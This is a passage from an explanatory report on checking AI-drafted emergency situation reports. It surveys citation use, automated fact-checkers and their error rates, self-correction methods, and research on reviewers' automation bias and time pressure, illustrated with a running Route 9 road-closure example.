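The second row has only 48 decisions. The researchers also didn't assign the supportive sources at random, and a physician who already found the AI's answer convincing may have read its sources more generously. Still, the drop from 92% to 35% is large.

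Something similar could happen with Route 9. A supervisor who heard on the radio that the bridge had reopened might see "closed" in the draft, open the road department's genuine post, and decide the radio message was about another bridge. No experiment has tested this, but a stale fact may be especially likely to cause this mistake because its source does support it.

### Why citations are still worth having

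In the same study, the AI's answer was right 93% of the time when most of the physicians who rated a question thought at least one source supported the answer, compared with 66% when they thought none did. Support from a source is useful evidence that an answer is right when facts change slowly, as they do in dermatology.

Citations can also make people more careful. In the earlier experiment described in *Show me the evidence*, people relied less on wrong answers when the answers listed sources. The researchers had vetted those sources for quality, so the result may not apply to links that a model picks. Li and Aral found that people who saw reference links clicked more and spent longer on the results than people who saw none, even though they also trusted the answers more.

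A citation on each claim saves a lot of time for a reader who has decided to check. If finding the source of a claim takes three minutes without a link and 30 seconds with one, checking a draft of 20 claims takes ten minutes instead of an hour. During a fast-moving fire, that difference could determine whether anyone checks the draft at all. A missing citation is also easy to notice. West Midlands Police did not acknowledge until January 2026 that the invented football match had come from Copilot. A blank space where the source should be would have led someone to ask where the match came from before the report was sent out.

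Citations also help after someone finds an error. If every line about the Route 9 closure carries the identifier of the road department's post, software can find them all when the department reopens the road, including copies in earlier reports and in messages to other agencies. Without identifiers, somebody has to search for "Route 9" and will miss a line that describes the same closure as "the Mill Creek crossing is shut".

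## Can software check a draft before a person sees it?

Software can open every citation in a draft, which few readers do. It is fairly good at finding statements that the sources contradict or don't mention. It can't recognize an outdated fact unless it has newer information to compare it with. If most of a draft is correct, most of the software's flags will probably be false alarms.

### Checking one claim at a time

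Most checkers split a draft into single claims, look for evidence on each one, judge whether the evidence supports it, and flag or rewrite the claims that fail. They split the draft because a sentence can be partly right. "Routes 9 and 14 are closed, and the high school has 40 free beds" contains three claims, and a checker that judges the whole sentence may pass it because two of the claims have good sources.

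*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) used a language model to split text into separate claims. The model also replaced pronouns and incomplete names, restored missing times and causes, added any other unstated context, and checked that each claim was specific enough to verify. In a 5 p.m. draft, "It reopened an hour ago" would become "Route 9 reopened at Mill Creek bridge at 4 p.m." If the model picks the wrong road for "it", the checker will test a claim that isn't in the draft.

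Evidence for checking a draft can come from the documents the drafting model received or from a new search. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) describes a method that runs up to five rounds of Google searches for each fact. For a county road closure, those searches may mostly find old copies of the notice, so the road department's feed is a better source.

Another model then usually gives the verdict. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) instructs its model to call a claim supported only if the evidence establishes all of it, and refuted if the evidence contradicts any part. If the evidence is missing or covers only part of the claim, the verdict is "not enough information". Under its rules, repeated copies of a passage can't outweigh conflicting evidence, which would help when four documents all copy one post about Route 9. A figure for a different year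 can't refute a claim, so a 2025 count of missing people in Kerr County couldn't refute a 2026 one.

Software won't be able to confirm or refute many true facts in an incident, because a deputy reported them by phone and nobody wrote them down. *From Ranked Documents to Reliable Contexts* (2026) describes a system that doesn't count such a claim as correct just because nothing contradicts it. A person has to check whether the claim is true.

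Software can flag a claim without changing it and let a reviewer decide, or it can rewrite the claim itself. Rewriting saves the reviewer time, but the software may replace a correct statement with a wrong one, and the reviewer won't know unless the original wording is still visible.

### Matching numbers and place names

Software can do some checks without a language model. For example, it can compare every place name in a draft with a list of the county's roads, towns and shelters, which would have caught "Whata Bod" on the Idaho weather map.

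Numbers are harder to check because the same number can appear in a source for an unrelated reason, as Kumar found with situation reports. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in research papers written by AI agents. They traced 211 reported results back to the agents' files and found that 53 had no proper support. Of those 53 results, 47 appeared in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. Searching for the number anywhere in the files accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported results.

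Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore built a checker that also compares the words around the number. For "40 free beds", a similar checker would look for a 40 in a record that mentions beds and the right shelter. It would then try nearby wrong numbers, such as 38 and 42. If one of them fit the records just as well, the match on 40 might be a coincidence, so the checker wouldn't certify it.

The checker certified 85 of the 211 results, and 78 of those were correct. Most of the results it didn't certify were also supported, so an uncertified number needs a closer look but isn't necessarily wrong. Given the same evidence, Claude Opus 5.5 recognized far more of the supported results, but it accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted 7. Among results the researchers hadn't used for tuning, 51 of the 52 that both methods accepted were correct.

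These figures may not apply to incident reports, because the checker skipped whole numbers. Counts of deaths, injuries and free beds are whole numbers, and small whole numbers are more likely to match by coincidence than a figure like 0.8749.

A strict comparison of numbers can also reject a lot of sound text. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) describes a commercial checker with such a rule. In testing, the rule rejected 107 claims that the source supported and 29 that it didn't, so about one rejection in five was correct.

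### Comparing a draft with the feed and the last report

A checker can compare each line with the official feed, but the result depends on which copy it reads and when. It will flag the Route 9 closure if it opens the road department's live page after the 4:40 p.m. correction. If it opens the page just before the correction, or uses the drafting tool's stored copy, it will approve the outdated line.

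A checker needs its own fresh copy of the feed and the time each record stops applying. *Stale-Document Poisoning* gave models the same old evidence on two dates, one when it was still valid and one after newer evidence had replaced it. The date alone rarely changed their answers. When the evidence also stated when it stopped applying, one large model switched to the current answer in all 50 cases, and another did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Smaller models improved less. These models were answering questions rather than checking drafts, but a checking model must also judge whether evidence still applies. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) uses a simpler record, a dated list of which document replaced which.

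Comparing the draft with the previous report reveals different problems. Suppose that the 3 p.m. report also listed a closure on Route 22.

| 3 p.m. report | 4:50 p.m. draft | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| Route 9 closed | Route 9 closed | No change, and still the 1:50 p.m. observation |
| Route 22 closed | (no mention) | Line missing, with no reopening notice |
| High school: 65 free beds | High school: 40 free beds | New count, as of 3:15 p.m. |
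| (no mention) | Route 14 closed | New line, with no source |

Checking the draft claim by claim would not find the missing Route 22 closure, because the draft contains no claim about it. Models are also poor at noticing omissions. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) planted errors in written chains of reasoning, and models caught 100% of contradictions and 95.6% of hallucinations but only 28.4% of omissions.

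Comparisons like this usually highlight what has changed, which would draw attention away from the Route 9 line, which is wrong because it hasn't changed. Software should therefore also list the unchanged lines about roads, shelters and evacuation zones, with the oldest as-of times at the top.

### Repairing a draft automatically

The simplest automatic repair is to give a model its draft and the sources and ask it to correct any mistakes. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Correction Can Amplify Hallucinations*, found that this can make a draft worse. When Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a small model, described photographs, 7% of its descriptions mentioned an object that wasn't in the picture. After self-correction, 8% did. The increase was barely larger than the variation between runs, but the descriptions also became less similar to ones that people had written.

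Newer models gave mixed results. Self-correction raised the share from 8% to 10.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5, left it at 12% for GPT-5.5, and lowered it from 3% to 1.7% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The researchers say the failures occur because models tend to interpret the source in their draft's favor when they reread it with the draft in view.

Their alternative, TIGER, separates the two readings. The model first lists the facts in the source as short triples, such as (Route 9, is, closed), before it has written anything. It then writes the draft and lists the draft's facts in the same form. Software gives each draft fact a risk score:

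risk = (1 − support) + 0.5 × conflict

A draft fact's support score is high when a source fact closely matches it, and its conflict score is high when a source fact has the same subject and relation but a different conclusion. Both scores run from 0 to 1. The 0.5 is the researchers' usual setting for descriptions. The model rechecks roughly the riskiest fifth of the facts against the original source, and the cycle repeats up to five times. TIGER lowered the share of descriptions with an invented object to 5%, 5% and 1% on the three newer models.

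Zhao and colleagues also tried TIGER on situation reports. They used CrisisFACTS, which combines social media posts and news about real disasters with lists of important facts that human assessors compiled. They chose one busy day from each of five events: a hurricane, a wildfire, a flood, an explosion and a tornado. The small Qwen model wrote a report for each day from the text and six images.

| Average over five days | Original draft | After TIGER |
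|---|---|---|
| Facts in the report that match the assessors' list | 65% | 96% |
| Facts on the assessors' list that appear in the report | 60% | 65% |

That is a large improvement in precision, but it comes from five reports written by one small model, and the researchers didn't test any other repair method on those reports. The repaired reports still left out about a third of the facts on the list.

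The repairs also made the reports more specific. For example, "numerous road closures" became "a 9-mile stretch of Interstate 95 in Dillon County". A driver can use the second version, but it goes out of date sooner. The test did not measure whether any fact was outdated.

The risk formula itself does not account for which of two facts is newer. Suppose an old notice contains (Route 9, is, closed), a new one contains (Route 9, is, open), and the software rates "closed" and "open" as 0.4 similar. A draft that says the road is closed has perfect support from the old notice and a conflict of 0.6 with the new one, which gives a risk of 0.3. A draft that says the road is open also gets 0.3.

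An invented road could get an even lower risk score. If the only fact in the sources is that Route 9 is closed, and the software rates "Route 14" as 0.8 similar to "Route 9", then "Route 14 is closed" has a support of (0.8 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 0.93, no conflict, and a risk of only 0.07. TIGER stops once every risk is below 0.3, so it could leave that line in. Comparing the road numbers directly would catch the error.

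Speed is another difficulty during an emergency. Five rounds took 199 seconds per photograph on one GPU, compared with 38.5 seconds for the original description. Three rounds took 133 seconds and kept most of the benefit. A situation report would probably take longer, because the hurricane sources alone contained 387 facts.

### Rating claims by plausibility

In the first hour after an earthquake, there may be no document to confirm a post about a collapsed bridge. In *LLM-based uncertainty assessment of social media situational signals for crisis reporting*, Douglas, Delos Reyes and Kitamoto (2026) instead asked whether such a post was plausible given the estimated shaking in that place.

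The estimates came from PAGER, a US Geological Survey system that quickly predicts an earthquake's likely deaths and economic losses and how many people felt each level of shaking. A small model, Gemma-2-9B, read each post with the estimates for its location. It rated the post's plausibility from 1 to 5 and its own confidence in that rating from 0 to 100. The researchers ran it three times for each post and averaged the results. They sorted the posts into four groups, by high or low plausibility and high or low confidence, and had the model write a separate report on each group.

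The researchers tested this on six earthquakes, one each in Chile, Nepal, Haiti and Japan and two in California. The abstract mentions over 200,000 posts, but the counts in the results add up to 28,681. Their main test was whether the ratings varied within each earthquake, and in all six they did. They measured the variation as entropy, which is zero if every post gets the same rating and 2.32 bits if all five ratings are equally common. For plausibility ratings, entropy ranged from 0.89 bits for Haiti to 1.82 for Napa, California.

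However, variation in the ratings doesn't measure their accuracy. Ratings picked at random would score close to 2.32 bits, higher than any of the six. Douglas and colleagues did not check whether the plausible posts were true, and they state that their method is not a fact-checking tool. The model also gave many confidence ratings of 100, which fits earlier findings that models are overconfident.

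A true post can look implausible. When a magnitude 7.7 earthquake struck Myanmar in March 2025, a high-rise building collapsed in distant Bangkok, although the rest of the city had little structural damage. Regional damage estimates would have made the first posts about the collapse look like rumors. Software that deletes implausible claims could therefore delete the most urgent one. It would be safer to treat a low plausibility rating as a reason to call someone near the building.

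The ratings would also do little to catch outdated facts. The method uses one fixed set of estimates for each earthquake, so it would rate "the bridge is closed" as equally plausible before and after the bridge reopens.

### When the checker shares the writer's mistakes

Many checkers are language models themselves, and a model is bad at checking its own work. *Verification Mirage* (2026) gave six models wrong answers to questions about medical images without revealing which model had written each answer. All six were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than other models', with odds of acceptance 2.3 to 8.5 times higher. At those odds, a checker that accepts 20% of other models' errors would accept 37% to 68% of its own. *PROVE* (2026) also found that every model it tested did worst when checking its own answers about medical images.

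Using a different model as the checker avoids this problem, but different models still share many errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. If two models were each wrong 8% of the time and their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.6% of cases. With a correlation of 0.56, both would be wrong in about 4.8% of cases, so when one was wrong, the other would be wrong too about 60% of the time.

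The researchers express the loss as an equivalent number of independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

The result is 1.4 for these three models. For ten judges built from five smaller models, with an average correlation of 0.21, it is 3.5. If three leading models all approve a line about Route 9, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems, especially if all three have read the same outdated notice.

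Choosing models from different companies may not help much. Hossain and colleagues found almost the same average correlation between leading models from different companies (0.42) as among three of Google's Gemini models (0.40), although *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors among models from the same developer. Decision models, a newer type that answers a closed question with a probability instead of writing text, don't seem to avoid the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that they tended to make the same errors as language models when grading work. Comparing a line of the draft with the live road feed is a more independent check than asking another model.

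### How many flags are real?

The best checkers are still wrong fairly often. The standard test, LLM-AggreFact, has 29,320 claims that people labeled as supported or unsupported by a document. Checkers are scored on balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported claims they accept and the share of unsupported claims they catch. A checker that always gives the same answer scores 50%. In November 2026, the best score was about 79.5%. Hobbs and Hinson reached it with GauntletScore, the product they sell, which virtually tied with a model called nimble-v4-max.

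The results were worse on summaries of full-length news articles, probably the closest match in the test to a situation report. GauntletScore scored 76%, and the six other systems with the highest overall averages scored 64% to 68%. Like citation precision, these scores don't measure whether a supported claim is still true.

Suppose a draft contains 40 claims, 2 of them wrong. A checker that catches 90% of errors will flag 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 of them on average. If it also flags 10% of the correct claims, that adds 38 × 0.1 = 3.8 false flags. About one in three flags (1.8 of 5.6) would then mark a real error. The other rows of this table use rates that Hobbs and Hinson measured.

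| Checker | Errors caught | Sound claims flagged | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 90% | 10% | 1.8 | 3.8 | 32% |
| GauntletScore, all texts | 77% | 18% | 1.5 | 6.9 | 18% |
| One decision model alone, all texts | 67% | 11% | 1.3 | 4.1 | 24% |
| GauntletScore, news summaries | 58% | 5% | 1.2 | 1.9 | 38% |

False flags are so common because sound claims outnumber wrong ones 19 to 1. If 10 of the 40 claims were wrong, the example checker would produce 9 true flags and 3 false ones. So as a drafting tool makes fewer errors, a larger share of the checker's flags will be false, even if the checker is as good as before. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, also notes that many detection methods flag too much, especially when hallucinations are rare.

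Plain accuracy is a misleading way to compare checkers for the same reason. The example checker judges 90% of the claims correctly, while a program that never flags anything would get 95%. *The Future of Facts* (2026) sets this kind of standard, counting a checker as useful only if it beats always giving the more common answer. That standard is too strict for an emergency, because a reviewer can dismiss a false flag in perhaps a minute, while a missed error could send an ambulance into floodwater.

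A reviewer with five minutes could spend 7.5 seconds on each of the 40 claims or almost a minute on each of the 5.6 flags. If checking a flag takes 30 seconds with a linked source, the reviewer will finish them all in about three minutes. If it takes three minutes without a link, the reviewer will finish only one, which is probably a false alarm. It makes sense to start with claims that a source contradicts and any flag about an evacuation order or a flooded road.

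Lines without flags can still be wrong. Even the example checker has a 19% chance of missing at least one of the two errors, if it catches or misses each one independently. At GauntletScore's average rate, the chance is 40%. An outdated line with a genuine source may get no flag, so the reviewer should use the remaining two minutes to call the road department about the oldest closure in the draft.

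## Why do reviewers miss errors in AI drafts, and what does time pressure do?

Reviewers probably miss errors in AI drafts because most of the text is right, all of it reads well, and checking every line takes more attention than they can spare. In experiments with planted errors, trained professionals often approved mistakes they knew enough to correct. Deadlines make people work faster but don't always make them rely more on AI. The effect depends partly on whether people see the AI's answer before forming their own.

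### Acting on a wrong line, or missing an absent one

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. A commission error is acting on wrong output, such as sending an ambulance on a long detour because the draft wrongly lists Route 9 as closed. An omission error is missing a problem because the software didn't mention it, such as sending the ambulance down Route 22 because the draft doesn't mention that the road is closed.

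Psychologists first studied these mistakes in aviation. In the 1990s Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave people a simulated flight task and a computer aid that sometimes failed. Other early experiments simulated the control of industrial processes. In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarizes their explanation, which is that people have limited attention and give less of it to a task that software seems to be handling.

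*For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, points out that missing information is especially hard to notice because the reader has to recognize what isn't there. Missing information is also common. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on AI summaries of patients' records. When a summary was inaccurate, they reported missing or confusing information more often than hallucinations.

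AI reviewers share this weakness. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems look for them. The best system caught 71. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they missed were all places where Litvak had deleted information.

### Planted errors in medical drafts

A 2025 simulation with doctors is the experiment that most closely resembles checking an incident draft. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, 20 primary care doctors reviewed and edited 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained a serious error. One reply misspelled the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated COVID-19 vaccination guidance. A third missed signs of a possible blood clot, and the fourth treated a child's diabetic emergency as a stomach bug.

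At least 65% of the doctors missed each error, and only one doctor caught all four. Between 35% and 45% sent the faulty replies unedited. So for each error, at least a fifth of the doctors edited the reply and still left the error in. An agency that treats edits as proof of a careful review would have wrongly accepted those replies. Afterward, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

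In a randomized trial reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All of them could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, but for half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors in the recommendations for three cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for doctors given sound recommendations.

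After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. This is an average over all six cases, so if the errors affected only the three flawed cases, the loss on those was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some doctors never read the bad advice, and the loss among those who did may have been larger.

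Other studies report much less harm, partly because they count it differently. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists examined lung samples with and without AI. Adopting a wrong AI output did harm in 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. But the AI was wrong in only 120 of the 5,264 observations, so about 10% of its wrong outputs did harm.

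*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reported a rate of about 7% in an experiment with 28 pathology experts and cited rates of 6% to 11% from earlier medical research. These rates count only cases where someone had the right answer without AI and gave it up, whereas the message simulation counted every error that got through, including any that a doctor wouldn't have recognized anyway.

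Human review can also work well. *For the record* cites a study in which review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A clinician who edits such a note has usually just spoken to the patient and remembers what the patient said.

Reading a faulty report can change what people remember. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026), 432 people received an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident. A day later, they read an AI-generated police report, which contained false details for some of them. The false details significantly impaired those participants' memory of the incident. A supervisor who checks a draft from memory may therefore be relying on a memory that the draft has already altered.

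### From a clinic to an operations center

Much like a supervisor reviewing a situation report, the doctors in the message simulation had to read a fluent draft, compare it with what they knew and approve it. A doctor can recognize a dangerous reply from training alone, but a supervisor can't know from training whether Route 9 has reopened. Supervisors may therefore miss stale facts more often than doctors miss medical errors. They may do better at catching errors that local knowledge exposes, such as a road placed in the wrong town.

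The nearest evidence from emergency work comes from trauma care. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 35 surgeons, physicians and other clinicians on 12 simulated cases of injured children. The clinicians had limited time to decide whether each child needed a blood transfusion, neurosurgery or both. In some cases, a simulated AI presented the patient information and then its recommendations, a quarter of which were wrong.

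The recommendation was wrong in 102 decisions. The clinicians finished 31 of these before the recommendation appeared and ran out of time on one. The table shows the other 70.

| Clinician's answer before the wrong recommendation appeared | Ended right | Ended wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 29 | 2 |
| Wrong | 1 | 26 |
| None yet | 6 | 6 |

Clinicians abandoned only 2 of the 31 correct answers they had already given. When they hadn't answered yet, they went on to answer wrongly half the time, though those may have been the hardest decisions. Across the whole experiment, the odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with information and recommendations from the AI as with no AI.

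*Between Compliance and Complexity* (2026) found that ambulance dispatchers used automatic vehicle assignment less for more complex emergencies. We can't tell from this whether their own choices were better. But if operations center staff behave the same way, they may be least careful with routine updates, such as a road closure that has appeared in the last three reports.

Neither the clinicians nor the dispatchers were checking a written draft, so there is still no measured miss rate for situation reports.

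### What a deadline changes

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) had 316 people solve logic puzzles about which medicine to give a sick alien. An AI suggested the best medicine about 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. Some participants saw a 60-second countdown for each puzzle but could keep working after it reached zero.

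| Group | Followed a poor suggestion | Seconds per puzzle | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the suggestion first, no timer | 41% | 76 | 77% |
| Saw the suggestion first, timer | 59% | 41 | 74% |
| Answered first, no timer | 36% | 79 | 79% |
| Answered first, timer | 44% | 55 | 76% |
| No AI, no timer | n/a | 86 | 66% |
| No AI, timer | n/a | 44 | 51% |

The time limit made people who saw the AI's suggestion first much more likely to follow a poor one. It had a smaller effect on those who answered before seeing it. Yet scores fell by only about 3 points in both groups, compared with 15 points for people without AI. Relying on the AI under a deadline was mostly a good choice, because its suggestions were better than what people could work out in the time.

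The result was weaker in another experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, in which 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a timer. Those who saw suggestions first followed poor ones 51% of the time without the timer and 56% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. People kept working quickly after the timer disappeared. Operations center staff who take shortcuts in the first hour of a flood might likewise keep taking them after the rush is over.

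More time can reduce or increase reliance on AI. In an experiment described in *Human-AI Use Patterns for Decision-Making in Disaster Scenarios* (2025), people disagreed with wrong AI predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. Mastrianni and colleagues cite another experiment in which people made an initial decision before seeing the AI's recommendation. Those with more time were more likely to change their minds and accept it.

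Both results make sense if people need time to move away from their first answer, an effect known as anchoring. A deadline makes a supervisor who starts with the draft more likely to miss its errors, and one who starts with the road department's page more likely to stick with what that page shows.

A common measure of this effect for numbers is the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

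Suppose a supervisor believes that 40 people are missing, and the draft gives an old count of 100. If the supervisor settles on 70, the weight given to the draft's count is 30/60 = 0.5. If 40 was right, the report now contains half of the draft's error. But a road is usually either open or closed, so if the draft gets its status wrong, the supervisor has to accept the whole error or reject it.

Rosbach and colleagues studied anchoring by having their experts estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images, first alone and then with AI two weeks later. The AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own first estimate, and its influence grew when time was short. Experts under a time limit didn't give up right answers more often, but the wrong answers they switched to were further from the truth. Earlier research is also divided. One study found more reliance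 on automation under time pressure, and another found less.

Starting with AI can improve work done in a hurry. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 people to read seven documents about polluted water and write an essay recommending what a city should do. The essays earned points for valid arguments, references to the documents and judgments about which sources to trust, and lost points for fabrications. Among people given 10 minutes, those who could use a chatbot only at the start averaged 3.80 points, while those without one averaged 2.75.

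With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start tended to write better essays, but with 30 minutes, people who started on their own tended to do better. Those who had the chatbot from the start also remembered less of the documents than those who never had it. The researchers found no case of the chatbot misrepresenting a document in their own tests, so the advantage at 10 minutes came from an accurate AI. The experiment doesn't show whether people in a hurry would have caught an error.

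People also say deadlines make them check less. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that links claims to their evidence, using tasks that lasted about 20 minutes. Over half of the participants mentioned lack of time as a barrier to using it properly. One said they relied on the AI more and spent less time checking because of the time limit.

A longer review also gives the facts more time to change. If a report has ten independent facts that each change every 3 hours on average, the chance that at least one changes during a ten-minute review is 43%. A supervisor who confirms the Route 9 line at the start of a long review may need to confirm it again at the end.

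### Why errors get through

Fluent writing makes a draft more convincing, according to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* adds that AI text is often indistinguishable from an expert's. For example, an AI summary of a patient's records described a narrowed heart valve as "severe" instead of "moderate", and nothing in the wording hinted at the mistake. Similarly, the sentence "Route 9 is closed" reads just as well after the road has reopened. It is plausible that fluency makes reviewers miss errors, but confirming this would take an experiment that gives reviewers the same errors in polished and clumsy text.

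Errors are also rare enough for reviewers to stop expecting them. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a study of 12,999 sentences in AI-written clinical notes, in which 1.47% were hallucinated and 44% of those were significant. At that rate, a significant hallucination would appear in about one of every eight 20-sentence reports. A reviewer who skimmed would usually miss nothing significant, and so would have little reason to start reading more carefully.

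In the message simulation, 4 of the 18 drafts (22%) contained a serious error. The researchers still suggested that the doctors had become less vigilant because most drafts were fine. If errors are rarer in everyday work, reviewers may be even less alert than those doctors.

Evidence on fatigue is mostly indirect. Built In's *What the Future of Human-AI Collaboration Looks Like for Emergency Response* reports a survey of 1,379 people at emergency communications centers, in which 74% said their center had open positions and burnout was the top staffing concern. The paper on the message simulation also lists burnout and workload as possible causes. But the simulation didn't compare tired doctors with rested ones, so it can't show how much fatigue mattered.

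There is better evidence that people resist information that contradicts what they already think. In the study by Mastrianni and colleagues, clinicians who had chosen a wrong answer switched in only 15 of 66 cases when the AI then recommended the right one. Evidence that seems to support a wrong answer can be just as harmful. Physicians in the experiment by Chanda and colleagues often gave up a right answer when a source appeared to support the AI's wrong one. The inspectors who examined the invented football match also found that West Midlands Police had shown confirmation bias, a tendency to favor information that fits an existing belief.

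### Deciding before reading the draft

A reviewer can reduce the draft's influence by forming an opinion before opening it. When timed, people in Swaroop and colleagues' experiment followed poor suggestions 44% of the time if they answered the puzzle first and 59% of the time if they saw the suggestion first. Answering first took 14 seconds longer per puzzle.

For a situation report, the supervisor could note the current status of the most important roads, shelters and evacuation zones before looking at the draft. Ten facts at 14 seconds each would add a little over two minutes. It would probably take much longer, because the puzzles had all the information on the screen and a supervisor may have to open several feeds or phone a shelter.

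The drawback is that people may also reject good information, as the clinicians did when they kept 51 wrong answers after seeing a correct recommendation. A supervisor who is sure the bridge is open might cross out a correct line saying it has closed again. If the notes and the draft disagree, the supervisor needs to call the source of record.

The order of human and AI opinions may matter less when the AI is reliable. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomized trial in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether its opinion came first or second.

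Some people may benefit more than others from answering before they see the AI's suggestion. Swaroop and colleagues found that people who followed poor suggestions in the first half of a session tended to follow them in the second half too. On hard puzzles with a timer, these people scored 55% when they saw the suggestion first and 70% when they answered first. The others scored about the same either way and were faster when they saw the suggestion first. This finding comes from an exploratory analysis of puzzle solvers, but an agency could use a short exercise with old drafts to find out which of its reviewers benefit from deciding first.

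### Highlighting doubtful facts

An experiment on highlighting the doubtful parts of a draft, which should direct a reviewer's attention to them, had discouraging results. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) had 192 people answer eight difficult medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini, which got four of them wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on words the model was unsure about.

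| What people saw | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty information | 67% | 66% |
| One score for the whole answer | 66% | 62% |
| A score for each step | 67% | 65% |
| Shaded words | 73% | 65% |

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy or the time people took. The shaded words made people agree with the AI more often. People who saw a score for each step searched the web on 25% of questions, compared with 34% for people who saw no uncertainty information. They may have felt that the scores made checking unnecessary. Li and Aral similarly found that people clicked on fewer links when the doubtful parts of an answer were marked.

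Explanations of AI output may not help reviewers catch its errors. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

Shading lines by the model's confidence would also be a poor way to find stale facts. When a model copies "Route 9 closed at Mill Creek bridge" from a genuine but outdated post, its confidence in the words is likely to be high, so the line would probably stay unshaded. Nobody seems to have tested whether reviewers would call the road department if the lines with the oldest as-of times were shaded instead.

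### Planting known errors

An agency could add errors to some drafts and tell reviewers that it does so. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary bags to keep screeners alert. If one draft in ten has a real error, planting one in every fifth draft would raise the share with at least one error from 10% to 28%. Reviewers would find something more often, and the agency would learn how many errors they catch.

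Measuring a reviewer's catch rate well would take a while. If a reviewer catches 14 of 20 planted errors, the estimate is 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%. At one planted error per five drafts, even those 20 errors would require 100 drafts.

Each planted error also takes up review time. If a reviewer needs three minutes to investigate a false road closure, 20 such errors take up to an hour. The larger risk is that a planted error reaches an ambulance crew. To prevent that, software would have to restore the correct line before release, whether or not the reviewer noticed the error. Planting errors in drafts from past incidents during training sessions would be safer, but reviewers might be more alert in training than during real work.

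No experiment appears to have tested whether planted errors make people better at checking AI-drafted incident information. The message simulation measured how many errors doctors missed, but it didn't test whether practice with such errors would help them catch more.

### Training and warnings

General training in AI doesn't prevent automation bias. All 44 doctors in the Pakistani trial had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output, and the flawed recommendations still lowered their scores. The course may have helped somewhat, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. In an emergency office with one employee, a course of that length would take up half of that person's working week.

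A warning takes much less time. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments set in a medical context, in which warnings about AI bias and errors reduced a biased AI's influence on people's decisions. A short warning above each draft would take seconds to read, though staff who see the same one every hour may stop noticing it.

In Spearing and colleagues' experiment, telling people to look for errors also largely prevented the false report from distorting their memory, as did, separately, showing them body camera footage of the incident. Looking for errors only requires reading more slowly. Watching footage takes as long as the footage lasts, but it gives the reviewer evidence that doesn't come from the draft. A live traffic camera at Mill Creek bridge could provide such evidence about Route 9 in a few seconds.

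Reviewers can also focus on what AI tends to leave out. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* found that AI-written notes most often omitted patients' social circumstances, normal findings and reported symptoms, and suggests that clinicians check these especially carefully. An emergency office could keep its own list of items its drafts have omitted, such as road closures that nobody has updated since the last report. Checking a draft against a ten-item list might take a minute or two.

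## Does a second reviewer catch what the first one missed?

A second reviewer usually catches some of the errors the first one missed, but fewer than if their misses were independent, because two people who compare the same draft with the same documents tend to overlook the same lines. A second check helps much more if the second reviewer calls the source of record, or decides what is true before seeing the first reviewer's verdict.

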